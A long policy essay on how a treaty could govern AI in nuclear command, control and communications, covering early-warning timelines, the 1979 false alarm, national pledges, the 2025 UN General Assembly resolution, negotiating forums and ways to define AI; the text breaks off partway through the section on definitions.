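# Designing a treaty on AI in nuclear command and control

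## Nuclear command and control, and where AI enters it

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of people, procedures, sensors, computers and links through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and transmits the order. Each of the nine nuclear-armed states has its own version. Several have pledged to keep humans in control of the decision, but no binding agreement specifies what that requires when artificial intelligence (AI) helps to filter radar signals, combine intelligence or draw up options for a head of state. A treaty could specify this. Its drafters would need to know which parts of NC3 they were regulating, what software already does there, and how quickly people in the system must act.

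Most of what outsiders know about NC3 comes from the United States. Governments classify most of the information, as Saltini (2025) points out in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, and NC3 differs between states because each builds it around its own forces and doctrine. The American system is therefore an example here, and others may be more or less automated.

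### What NC3 does

American doctrine separates NC3 from nuclear command and control, or NC2. NC2 is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations. NC3 is the equipment, staff and procedures that make this possible. Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, calls NC2 the ways and NC3 the means in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025). The distinction matters for drafting because a ban on AI "in nuclear command" could mean that no software may make the president's decision or, much more broadly, that no AI may run anywhere in NC3.

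Doctrine gives NC2 five functions, and NC3 is the means of carrying them out:

- Force management: assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying nuclear forces and weapons.
- Planning: writing and revising plans for nuclear use.
- Situation monitoring: collecting, assessing and passing on information about forces, possible targets, emerging nuclear powers and events of interest around the world. Early warning, the detection and assessment of a possible missile attack, belongs here.
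- Decision-making: assessment, review and consultation on whether to use nuclear weapons.
- Force direction: carrying out the decision, which includes halting an operation and disabling or destroying weapons.

Nuclear command and control has to meet two demands, which *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, calls the "always/never rule". Weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and nobody must ever be able to use them without that order. These demands conflict because extra locks and checks help prevent unauthorized use but take time that may not be available when the president gives the order.

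The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites some estimates that the American NC3 architecture has 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems. The Air Force alone owns more than 100, by Shanahan's account, and a much larger number of ordinary military networks and sensors feed into them or could do so.

### From sensor to launch crew

Suppose Russia launches intercontinental missiles at the United States. In a timeline compiled by Global Zero (2020), a disarmament group, an infrared satellite detects the hot plume of a rocket about one minute after launch, and the rocket's motors burn for four to seven minutes. The satellite immediately sends its data to several places, including the Pentagon's command centre, US Strategic Command and NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that assesses missile warnings. Ground radars provide a second check. American practice requires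 warning from at least two independent kinds of sensor, a rule known as dual phenomenology, because a fault or trick that affects an infrared telescope is unlikely to affect a radar in the same way.

Officers then hold a series of scripted conference calls. In the first they assess the warning data. If the evidence of an attack grows stronger, they convene a missile attack conference with the president, the defence secretary and senior commanders to confirm the details and coordinate a response. The president can choose among prepared strike options, which a military aide carries in a briefcase, or ask for one adapted to the crisis. To give an order, the president reads out codes from a personal card. Staff at the Pentagon turn the order into a short encrypted message and send it by several routes, including very low frequency radio, which reaches submarines under water. Crews in the missile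 silos' control centres check that the message is authentic, and no crew member can launch alone. Bombers can turn back after take-off, but missiles cannot be recalled after launch.

An intercontinental missile takes a little under thirty minutes to arrive, which limits the time for warning and decision. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, subtracts two minutes for the launch procedure of land-based missiles, or twelve for submarines, and gets a maximum of eighteen to twenty-eight minutes for warning and decision together. A declassified 1975 RAND report, published by the National Security Archive (2019), used a different end point, the moment when Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude. It estimated that this would happen "about seven minutes" after the president's decision. That leaves about twenty-three minutes of a thirty-minute flight for everything up to the decision,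 including detection, assessment and assembling the conference. Hays puts the warning of an intercontinental attack at fifteen to thirty minutes, depending on trajectory and origin. At the low end, the same subtraction leaves eight minutes. For missiles launched from a submarine close to the coast, there may be only minutes in total.

These minutes matter because of a posture called launch on warning, which allows a state to retaliate after it has detected an attack but before any warhead lands. Its main purpose is to save missiles in fixed silos, which an attacker can target in advance, whereas submarines at sea can wait. A treaty would have to define its terms, because sources use them inconsistently. The Nuclear Threat Initiative uses "launch under attack" for firing before the incoming missiles hit, but Hays uses it for waiting until the first detonations. The United States deliberately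 leaves unclear whether it would fire before impact or wait. Congress was worried enough about the lack of time to order a study of ways to give the president more, and Chambers, Warden and colleagues, in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, record the worry that the United States might launch on a false warning.

### The false alarm of November 1979

US early-warning systems have produced false warnings. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD showed a large Soviet missile attack on the United States. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Duty officers convened a threat assessment conference. Fighter aircraft took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard.

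Meanwhile, officers checked the data coming directly from the satellites and radars, none of which was detecting any missiles. After about six minutes they concluded that there was no attack. They never escalated to a missile attack conference, a point Defense Secretary Harold Brown covered in a memorandum to President Carter eleven days later. The false warning came from a training tape simulating a Soviet attack, which had fed into the live warning computer.

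Human judgement helped because the officers treated the computer's picture as a claim to be checked, and they had separate satellite and radar data to check it against. It presumably also helped that no Soviet–American crisis was under way that morning, so an all-out attack would have been unexpected. If one program had merged the satellite and radar data into a single assessment with a single confidence score, the officers would have needed a way to separate the data again. On the other hand, software that compared the display with the raw sensor readings might have flagged the mismatch in seconds. AI can make such checks harder or easier in the same ways, depending on how a state's system is designed.

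### What AI does now, and what remains a proposal

Early warning has been partly automated from the start. In the 1950s the SAGE air defence network used large computers to process radar data and track aircraft, and by the 1970s American satellites automatically distinguished missile plumes from background clutter. These programs followed rules written by engineers. Saltini distinguishes them sharply from deep learning, in which a model with up to trillions of adjustable numbers learns correlations from data. A rule-based program fails in situations its rules don't cover, and an engineer can usually find out why, whereas even the developers of a deep learning model have trouble reconstructing how it got from input to output.

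*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes present American warning systems as semi-automated. They detect and track possible launches, and human operators interpret the results. Machine learning is arriving first in this sensor processing. In 2024 the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it was likely to be a missile. The Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that tell missile trajectories apart in a cluttered sky. These development efforts are documented, but they are not evidence that such a model is now part of the process for alerting the president.

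Data fusion, the merging of many sources into one picture, is at an earlier stage. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Hays questions how any such tool should treat data from satellites that lack nuclear certification. The older warning satellites have passed this formal process, which is meant to show that they will perform exactly as intended even under attack, but newer networks of many cheaper satellites may feed into NC3 without it. Nobody has settled how much weight a fused assessment should give to data from the uncertified satellites.

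The clearest report of AI inside NC3 concerns cyber defence. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) write that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. They add that some progress continues, and give the use of AI in NC3 cybersecurity as an example.

The record on using AI for summaries and options consists mostly of intentions. General Anthony Cotton, as head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", with a human in the loop for all actions critical to the president's decision. Hays adds that the command has begun to explore this and that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3. The literature also discusses what AI could do, such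 as model how a crisis might escalate, simulate an adversary's reply to a given move, or detect that an enemy is jamming a link and reroute messages faster than an operator could. The US is designing its next strategic communications satellites to accommodate AI later. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, sees gains in more routine work such as planning and predictive maintenance, where there is more time to correct errors.

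No nuclear-armed state has publicly proposed handing the launch decision to AI. Congress stated in the defence act for 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a presidential decision. This is a statement of policy, and it does not settle how AI may be used in the steps before the decision.

Sources disagree about how far the integration of AI has gone. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence of any nuclear state intending to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems. A year later, in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams wrote that AI was already entering parts of the nuclear enterprise, in intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support. They differ partly because they wrote at different times and partly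 because Williams also counts the systems around NC3. She names no particular nuclear system and relies on conventional wars for examples. Shanahan, too, considered indirect integration, through neighbouring systems, "all but certain", and this seems the best reading of the evidence for now. AI is in NC3's cyber defences, in development for warning sensors, and in regular use in the conventional intelligence work from which nuclear decision-makers also draw. In the 2026 war against Iran, the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify targets.

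That last route is hard to police because the people who receive the information may not know AI was involved. For example, an analyst could use a language model to summarize reports, a second analyst could cite the summary, and a commander could then hear the conclusion in a conference call with no mention of the model. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

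### What AI could do to a warning

AI's most attractive promise is fewer false alarms. Besides filtering tracks, software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or use odd readings to detect a broken sensor. Agahi mentions both uses, and the second would address a real problem, since technical failures caused several past false alarms. However, deep learning models sometimes confidently detect things that are not there. According to Saltini, such an error could make a harmless signal look like a missile or hide a real one.

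There is also a statistical difficulty that better software reduces without removing. Take some invented round numbers. Say the chance of a real attack in any year is 1 in 1,000, the system never misses one, and it produces one false alarm a year. An alarm then has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real. Now let new software cut false alarms a hundredfold, to one in a century. This is an enormous improvement, and yet an alarm would still be false about ten times out of eleven, because real attacks are so rare. Meanwhile the crew on duty, who have never seen an alarm, have every reason to find this one convincing. (In a severe crisis the odds of a real attack go up and the sum changes, but the pressure to act goes up too.)

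The rarity of attacks also makes models harder to train. No state has ever launched a nuclear missile attack on another, so developers have no recordings of one and must rely on data from test launches, space launches and simulations. A model that distinguishes these well from sunlight and debris may still perform badly in a mass attack with decoys, jamming and damaged sensors, and developers cannot reliably measure its error rate on an event that has never happened.

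AI can give leaders more time to decide by shortening the assessment of a warning. Hays suggests that clearer warning data would allow longer conferences among more people, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* lists extra time for decision-makers among the stabilising effects. It is less certain that leaders would keep this time, since commanders could use it for faster response plans. Williams warns of a point at which people must rely on AI to keep up. Military organisations already trade accuracy for speed where they think they must. The Nautilus Institute's *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile EW and NC3* (2026), a reading of a partly released American instruction, describes a doctrine for regional warning that accepts possible false warnings in exchange for time to alert.

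An adversary can also attack the software. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* lists data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from or works with, and notes that AI gives hackers more to attack. Shanahan adds forged audio or video of leaders and disinformation aimed at the indicators that warning staff watch. Even without a malfunction, if AI could reliably find submarines and mobile missile launchers, the state that owned them might doubt that its forces would survive a first strike and might feel pressed to use them early.

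A person would still have a chance to catch most of these errors, so the risk depends heavily on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Shanahan expects this bias to be worst under time pressure, ambiguity and stress, all of which a missile warning would involve. Hays cites the American cruiser *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as an example of what can happen when people have little time to decide. The case is a poor example of over-trust, though, because the ship's system correctly showed the airliner climbing, while crew members under pressure reported that it was descending towards them.

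There is less controlled evidence from security settings than the frequent warnings about automation bias suggest. In the largest experiment, published in 2024 as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task with advice from either a human or an AI, and varied how competent the adviser was said to be. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little tended to over-rely on it, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The difficulty of the task and the adviser's described competence also affected how much people relied on the advice.

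The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the result can't give an error rate for a trained warning crew. It is still evidence against treating automation bias as a constant that a designer could allow for. Officers can also err by trusting the machine too little, as when they dismiss a correct warning or a correct finding that a sensor is broken. If a little knowledge is riskier than none, a short familiarisation course could leave people in the warning chain more likely to misjudge the machine than if they had taken no course.

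## Political pledges, codes of conduct and the case for a binding treaty

Nuclear-armed states have so far responded to these risks with pledges. Between 2022 and 2025, the United States, the United Kingdom, France, China and India each stated publicly that people would keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. These pledges are not legally binding. A treaty would be, but its value would depend on what a legal obligation adds to a pledge and on which states joined.

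### What each kind of commitment obliges

A political commitment is a public pledge that creates no legal obligation. A government that breaks one may lose credibility, and other governments may protest or drop pledges of their own, but they have no legal claim against it. A new government can change the policy without giving notice.

Codes of conduct are usually political commitments too, but they are more detailed than a one-line pledge, and many states accept the same text. The 2002 Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation is an example close to the nuclear field. Subscribing states promise to announce missile and space launches in advance and file a yearly declaration about their programmes. The United States, Russia and India subscribe, but China does not. A subscriber that files nothing breaks no law, but the omission is easy to spot because everyone knows what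 was due and when.

A treaty creates obligations under international law for the states that join it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, parties must carry out a treaty in good faith, and a serious ("material") breach by one may give the others grounds to suspend or end it. An injured state can also demand that the breach stop and take countermeasures, meaning proportionate acts that would otherwise be unlawful. No police force enforces these rules. The International Court of Justice can rule on a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction, and nuclear-armed states are unlikely to accept it for disputes about their command systems.

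Most arms control treaties also let parties withdraw. A party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, after years of accusing Russia of breaking it. By then the two sides had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it, so a treaty can be worth making even if it ends in a breach.

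A political pledge can also be legally binding. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had legally bound itself to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because its president and ministers had publicly said it would stop and the court found that they meant to be bound. No other state had to sign or accept anything. In principle, a head of state could legally bind their country to keep human control over nuclear use with one sufficiently clear statement. The AI pledges probably fall short of this, because they describe national policy and the court said it would interpret narrowly any statement that limits a state's freedom of action.

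### The pledges so far

France, the United Kingdom and the United States made the first joint pledge in 2022, in a paper on responsible nuclear practice for that year's NPT review conference. They promised human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. This wording covers at least some of what happens before a leader decides.

China joined the United States in a narrower pledge on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Xi and Biden met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They signed no agreement, and the pledge is recorded in the two governments' published accounts of the meeting. Biden left office two months later, and his successors have no legal duty to keep the pledge or even to announce that they have dropped it.

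In the United States, Congress put the principle of positive human action into section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2025. The section also lists the functioning of weapons and the validation of messages from command authorities among the safeguards that AI should not compromise. A statute is harder to change than a pledge made in a speech, since Congress would have to amend or repeal it. But other states cannot invoke a domestic law, and this section sets no penalty for a breach.

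India's delegate at the United Nations said in November 2025 that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons. The delegate made the remark almost in passing, while explaining why India had abstained on a resolution about AI in nuclear command (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*, 2025).

### The General Assembly vote of 2025

That resolution, 80/23, was the General Assembly's first attempt to address the subject, according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025). Mexico proposed it after consultations that began in July 2025, and assured other delegations that it would cost nothing and create no new body. The First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved it by 115 votes to 8 with 44 abstentions. On 1 December the full Assembly adopted it by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions.

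The text, UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), has four operative paragraphs. In them the Assembly:

- demanded human control and oversight over NC3 systems, including those that use AI, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons;
- urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming this, and affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons";
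- called for common understandings and confidence-building measures in existing disarmament forums;
- put the subject on the provisional agenda for its next session, in autumn 2026.

The Assembly also asked nuclear-weapon states to tell relevant forums how they carry out these policies, but made this voluntary and "without prejudice to national security". A state could therefore publish a sentence about human control, withhold everything else as secret, and still claim to have done what the Assembly asked. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea could also argue that the request to publish policies is not addressed to them, because "nuclear-weapon State" in the NPT covers only five other countries.

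Although the resolution uses the word "demands", the UN Charter allows the Assembly only to make recommendations on such matters. Resolutions sometimes help to create customary international law, which arises when states generally follow a practice and accept it as law, but this one is unlikely to do so. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice found that earlier Assembly resolutions did not show such acceptance, partly because many states had voted against them or abstained. The problem is worse here because none of the nine states whose practice matters most voted in favour.

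Their reasons differ, and some directly affect whether a treaty is possible. Russia gave its reasons in the debate before the vote, recorded in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), and India gave its reasons at the later meeting. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, summarises the positions of China, Pakistan and the three Western powers.

| State | Vote | Reason given |
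|---|---|---|
| United States, United Kingdom, France | Against | The text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for NC3 |
| Russia | Against | Premature, with no agreed definition of AI or human control; a matter mainly for nuclear-armed states, within wider talks on strategic stability |
| Israel, North Korea | Against | Their statements on 30 October dealt with other nuclear resolutions |
| China | Abstained | Similar to the other nuclear-weapon states |
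| India | Abstained | Key concepts lack a shared meaning; AI could improve NC3; states should not stigmatise a whole technology |
| Pakistan | Abstained | The text left out AI risks outside NC3, and differences in how states run NC3 and what they disclose |

The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic as the other three opponents.

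The three Western votes are the hardest to reconcile with earlier policy. In the preamble, the Assembly took note of the British and French pledge on human control and of the American one with China. The objection about benefits is correct in that the preamble mentions AI's usefulness for disarmament and its verification, but not for better warning or communications. Still, no paragraph of the resolution forbids AI in NC3. Australia made a similar complaint about balance and voted in favour, and Japan, which depends on American nuclear protection, abstained. The three powers may also have disliked the scope of the demand, which covers NC3 systems as a whole, while their own pledge covers only actions critical to a decision. RSIS suggests that they also wanted to stop even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct.

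The United States also objected more broadly to international rules on AI. It supported a resolution on military AI in general in 2024 but, after a change of government, voted against the successor resolution in 2025. Klare quotes the delegation's warning about "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology".

Russia's point about definitions is more serious for anyone drafting a treaty, and some supporters of the resolution partly shared it. Switzerland voted in favour but thought the text failed to explain what human control means for nuclear weapons in particular, or how the follow-up work should proceed. Egypt regretted that Mexico had given up much of the draft's ambition to seek agreement, and that the nuclear-weapon states had still not supported it. The softer text may have won over some of their allies, but no nuclear-armed state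 voted for it.

On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons ended their first review conference with a declaration on nuclear dangers. They warned that using AI in command and early-warning systems could make nuclear weapons more dangerous, and urged nuclear-armed states to keep people in charge, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. The treaty's parties have renounced nuclear weapons, so none of them has a nuclear command system to which the call could apply.

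### The argument for a binding treaty

Several groups want governments to go further. In 2025 the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, proposed a framework that combines red lines with regular reporting and peer review of national safeguards. The Rome Declaration of July 2026 called for a treaty. American and Chinese experts working through the Brookings Institution in Washington have made proposals for their governments.

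The reasoning behind a treaty can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

1. An error in one state's NC3 endangers other states, so the risk is shared.
2. Restraint by one state does not reassure the others.
3. The existing pledges are too vague to guide conduct or expose a breach.
4. States can agree on precise rules and check whether others follow them.
5. **Therefore**, nuclear-armed states should conclude a binding treaty on AI in NC3.

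The risk from AI in NC3 is shared between countries. If software in one country produces a convincing false warning and its leaders retaliate against an attack that never happened, people in other countries die. Each state already has a strong reason to prevent this, since it would suffer the counterattack, but it also weighs the danger of a mistaken launch against the danger of failing to respond to a real attack. It has less reason to count the harm that its mistake would do to others, so it may accept more risk of a false alarm than its neighbours would choose for it. Software that reduced false alarms would make other countries safer too, so the shared risk is a reason to regulate how states use AI in NC3 but a poor argument for excluding it altogether.

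The claim about reassurance is true of some uses of AI and doubtful for others. France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to keep launch decisions under human control without waiting for Russia or China to do the same. A state gives up little by doing this, whatever its rivals do, because a machine that could start a nuclear war by mistake is mostly a danger to its owner. The incentives are different for warning and planning software. A commander who thinks a rival can assess an attack and prepare a response in two minutes may not want to take ten. Even if the rival has kept slow human checks, they don't reassure the commander, who can't see them.

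A treaty would help with this only if each side had some reason to believe that the other was complying. The strongest objection to a treaty is that compliance is hard to confirm when the software is secret. A signature is some evidence of intent, because a government that plans to break a rule runs a greater risk of exposure and embarrassment if it has formally accepted that rule. But it is weak evidence, and a general responsible for the survival of a missile force would be unwise to rely on it alone.

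The pledges are vague. Suppose a state installs a program that merges all warning data, ranks the possible responses and shows the president one recommended strike, with ninety seconds to approve or reject it. The Lima affirmation's wording, "human control over the decision", does not settle whether this arrangement complies. A government could argue that it does, and a critic could argue that the machine makes the decision and the president only signs it.

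Adding detail fixes vagueness, and a text can be detailed without being binding. The Hague Code has no legal force, yet it specifies exactly what subscribers should send and when. Article VI of the NPT is binding and requires the parties to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament, but more than fifty years later they still dispute whether the nuclear powers have done so. Vagueness is therefore a reason to write more detailed rules, but putting those rules in a treaty requires a further reason.

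Durability is probably the best further reason for a binding treaty. A ratified treaty survives a change of government unless the new government formally and visibly withdraws. The American reversal on military AI between 2024 and 2025 shows how quickly a political position can change without a binding commitment. A treaty also gives lawyers and procurement officials in a defence ministry an obligation to cite when a contractor proposes something doubtful. But ratification is hard to secure in the United States, where it needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate. The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, and in 2025 the United States told the First Committee that it was not pursuing ratification. A treaty that the main states never ratify could achieve less than a good code of conduct.

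Nuclear-armed states have agreed on rules in this secretive area before. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Accidents Measures Agreement, a binding accord of unlimited duration. Each side agreed to maintain and improve its arrangements to guard against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They also agreed to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects, or if there were signs of interference with those systems, where either could create a risk of nuclear war. India and Pakistan concluded an agreement on nuclear weapons accidents in 2007.

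The 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is the closest precedent for a treaty on AI in NC3. It shows that states can accept legal obligations on command systems despite their sensitivity. But the agreement has no inspections, and each party improves its safeguards "as it deems necessary", so each sets its own standard. The two countries were able to accept a legal duty on this subject partly because it was so loose. A treaty with exact rules about software would be much more demanding.

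Recent evidence counts against Russia's pessimism about definitions. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that nearly 130 countries agreed in September 2026 on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons systems. These are mainly conventional weapons, and the agreement took more than a decade of talks, but it suggests that states with opposed interests can agree on definitions. Checking one another's NC3 is a separate and harder problem, so the premise about precise rules remains only half established.

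The argument makes a good case for detailed rules that several nuclear-armed states accept together. The case for making all of those rules legally binding is weaker, because it depends on ratification and some way of checking compliance. A short treaty with a few prohibitions, and the technical detail in a separate document that the parties can revise more easily, would fit the evidence better than a single binding text.

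### A code first, or confidence-building first

Emily Crawford, a specialist in the law of armed conflict at the University of Sydney, has made the case for a non-binding code. In general, governments can adopt a code without ratification, and officials who fear being bound by a badly drafted clause can accept more detail because a mistake has no legal consequences. Governments can also revise a code as the technology changes, which matters more for software than it did for missile silos. A treaty that defined AI by the systems of 2020 would already describe the systems of 2026 poorly.

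In 2008 seventeen states, including the United States and China, endorsed the Montreux Document on private military companies, which is not a treaty. One part of it restates the legal obligations that states already have, and another lists good practices for hiring and supervising contractors. A similar document on AI in NC3 could easily list good practices. But it would have few legal obligations to restate, because there is little existing law about how a state must design its nuclear command system. That part of the document would therefore carry less authority than its counterpart in the Montreux Document.

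A code would also share the pledges' weakness if a government came to see it as a constraint. A state could follow it for years, discover in a crisis that an AI tool gave it an advantage, and immediately stop complying without breaking any law. Supporters of a code can fairly answer that a treaty would hardly restrain a government that thought its survival was at stake. That argument is less convincing for the long periods between crises, when a legal duty has time to influence how ministries choose designs, sign contracts and train crews.

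Others think that even a code should wait for confidence-building measures, which are exchanges of information, notifications or contacts meant to reduce mistrust. RSIS sees the 2025 resolution as valuable mainly because it opened a continuing dialogue, from which norms and confidence-building measures could gradually grow. The Assembly's request for "common understandings" fits this approach, and Russia's complaint about undefined terms gives it some support. If American and Chinese officials mean different things by "human control", they could sign a treaty and each sincerely accuse the other of breaking it.

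Confidence-building is also useful in its own right. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link in 1963, nine years before their first treaty limiting nuclear arms, and the link would have been worth having even without a treaty. The danger is that states start with confidence-building and never move on to a treaty. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, describes the resolution as a cautious step that rivalry and uneven commitments still limit, and both problems could persist through many years of exchanges. A sensible safeguard would be to tie early exchanges to a product with a deadline, such as an agreed list of terms within a year, so that delay is at least visible.

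### Who would join, and where they would negotiate

The talks on conventional autonomous weapons show the risk of choosing the wrong forum, or a suitable forum with the wrong rules. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified and whose members decide by consensus. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations on an agreement. Before the November conference in Geneva, seven countries (Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control.

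Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that on 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. Campaigners blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement but admitted that it could also be viewed less favourably.

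The consensus rule was a bigger obstacle than a lack of support. A year earlier, the General Assembly had adopted a resolution on these weapons, with a view to future negotiations, by 164 votes to 6. That margin is overwhelming under majority voting, but in a consensus forum one determined state can hold back all the others. The possibility of a veto also affects the talks long before the final day, because delegates who expect one tend to remove whatever might provoke it.

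Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons could leave the forum. Other states did this to conclude treaties on landmines in the 1990s and cluster munitions in the 2000s, without the United States, Russia or China. Those treaties still mattered because many of the countries that joined had used or stored the weapons. For AI in NC3, this route would achieve almost nothing. Changing the voting rules can stop a reluctant state from blocking others but can't make it join, and only nine states have nuclear forces. If all nine refused, the treaty would regulate none of their nuclear command systems.

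A bilateral agreement between the United States and either Russia or China would be the quickest to negotiate. The 1971 agreement was bilateral, and the Lima affirmation gives Washington and Beijing a statement to build on. Two governments can also exchange secrets that neither would share with a hundred others. But American planners think about Russia and China at the same time, and would hesitate to accept a restriction on software they would use against both if only one of them had accepted it too.

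The P5, the five nuclear-armed states that the NPT recognises, would include all three. The five already meet to discuss nuclear doctrine and risk, and in January 2022 they jointly affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The group is also close to the format Russia says it prefers, with talks mainly among states that have nuclear weapons. But Russia invaded Ukraine the month after that statement, and relations among the five have been poor since. The format also leaves out India and Pakistan, whose missiles can reach each other's territory within minutes, so their leaders would have the least time to question a machine's warning. India rejects calls to join the NPT as a non-nuclear state, so it would be unlikely to accept rules from a group based on that treaty's categories. A separate agreement between India and Pakistan, building on their 2007 accord, looks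 more realistic.

An open treaty would have the widest legitimacy, and there are practical reasons to include some non-nuclear states. Australia hosts a ground station at Pine Gap that relays data from American early-warning satellites, so rules about AI in warning systems could apply to equipment on its soil. The UN has begun to host wider discussion. In June 2026 it held a three-day informal exchange on military AI in Geneva, the first such meeting under its auspices, according to Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. The meeting had no mandate to negotiate.

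Opening the negotiations to all states would also bring in the argument about disarmament. Three of the 2025 resolution's four operative paragraphs include the phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", because many states fear that rules for operating nuclear weapons more safely will make the weapons look permanent. Zimbabwe's delegate explained that its vote in favour was not a licence to use them. Nuclear-armed states would resist a technical agreement that also committed them to a new disarmament timetable. Negotiators trying to agree rules on software could easily spend the first years on the preamble's disarmament language.

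The conditions a treaty sets for taking effect can delay it for decades. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, opened for signature in 1996, needs ratification by 44 named countries. By October 2025 it had 178 ratifications but was still not in force, because some of the 44 had not ratified it. Drafters of a treaty on AI in NC3 could instead let it take effect between the first two nuclear-armed states to ratify it, and leave it open to the rest. They would probably have to include a right to suspend certain limits if a major rival stayed out for too long, because the first two might never sign without it.

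## Defining AI, the systems covered and human control

Before governments can ratify a treaty on AI in nuclear command and control, they have to agree on what counts as AI, which systems the treaty covers, and what counts as human control. These definitions affect one another. A strict rule on human control achieves little if the treaty covers only the launch procedure, while a treaty that covered every military computer could place only weak requirements on each one. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* finds no agreed definitions for the use of AI in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put the principle of human control into practice.

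### AI or older automation

Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, describes AI as computerised processes that emulate tasks people have traditionally done. On that description, AI has been part of NC3 since the Cold War, and a treaty that adopted it would cover almost every computer in the system. Drafters who want a sharper line could define AI in one of three ways:

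- By technique: "software that derives its behaviour, in whole or in part, from training on data".
- By function: "software that detects or identifies objects, predicts events, or generates or ranks courses of action, whatever its design".
- By effect: "software whose error could change a decision on nuclear use or shorten the time for making it".

The definition by technique focuses on what is new about recent AI, which is that its own developers struggle to explain its output. It also depends on a fact that developers know, which is whether they trained the program. The European Union's AI Act, which doesn't apply to military systems, takes a similar approach and excludes software that only executes rules written by people.

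However, software doesn't have to learn from data to be dangerous. In September 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. A treaty that defined AI by technique would not cover a similar failure. Contractors could also use a language model to write an ordinary rule-based program. The finished program would contain no trained parameters, so it would fall outside the definition even if nobody had fully checked the code. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan think it likely that some suppliers to the nuclear enterprise will adopt AI (*Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, 2025). A treaty that named a particular technique could also soon become outdated. Most of today's large models use the transformer architecture, and Saltini points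 out that a better one could displace it.

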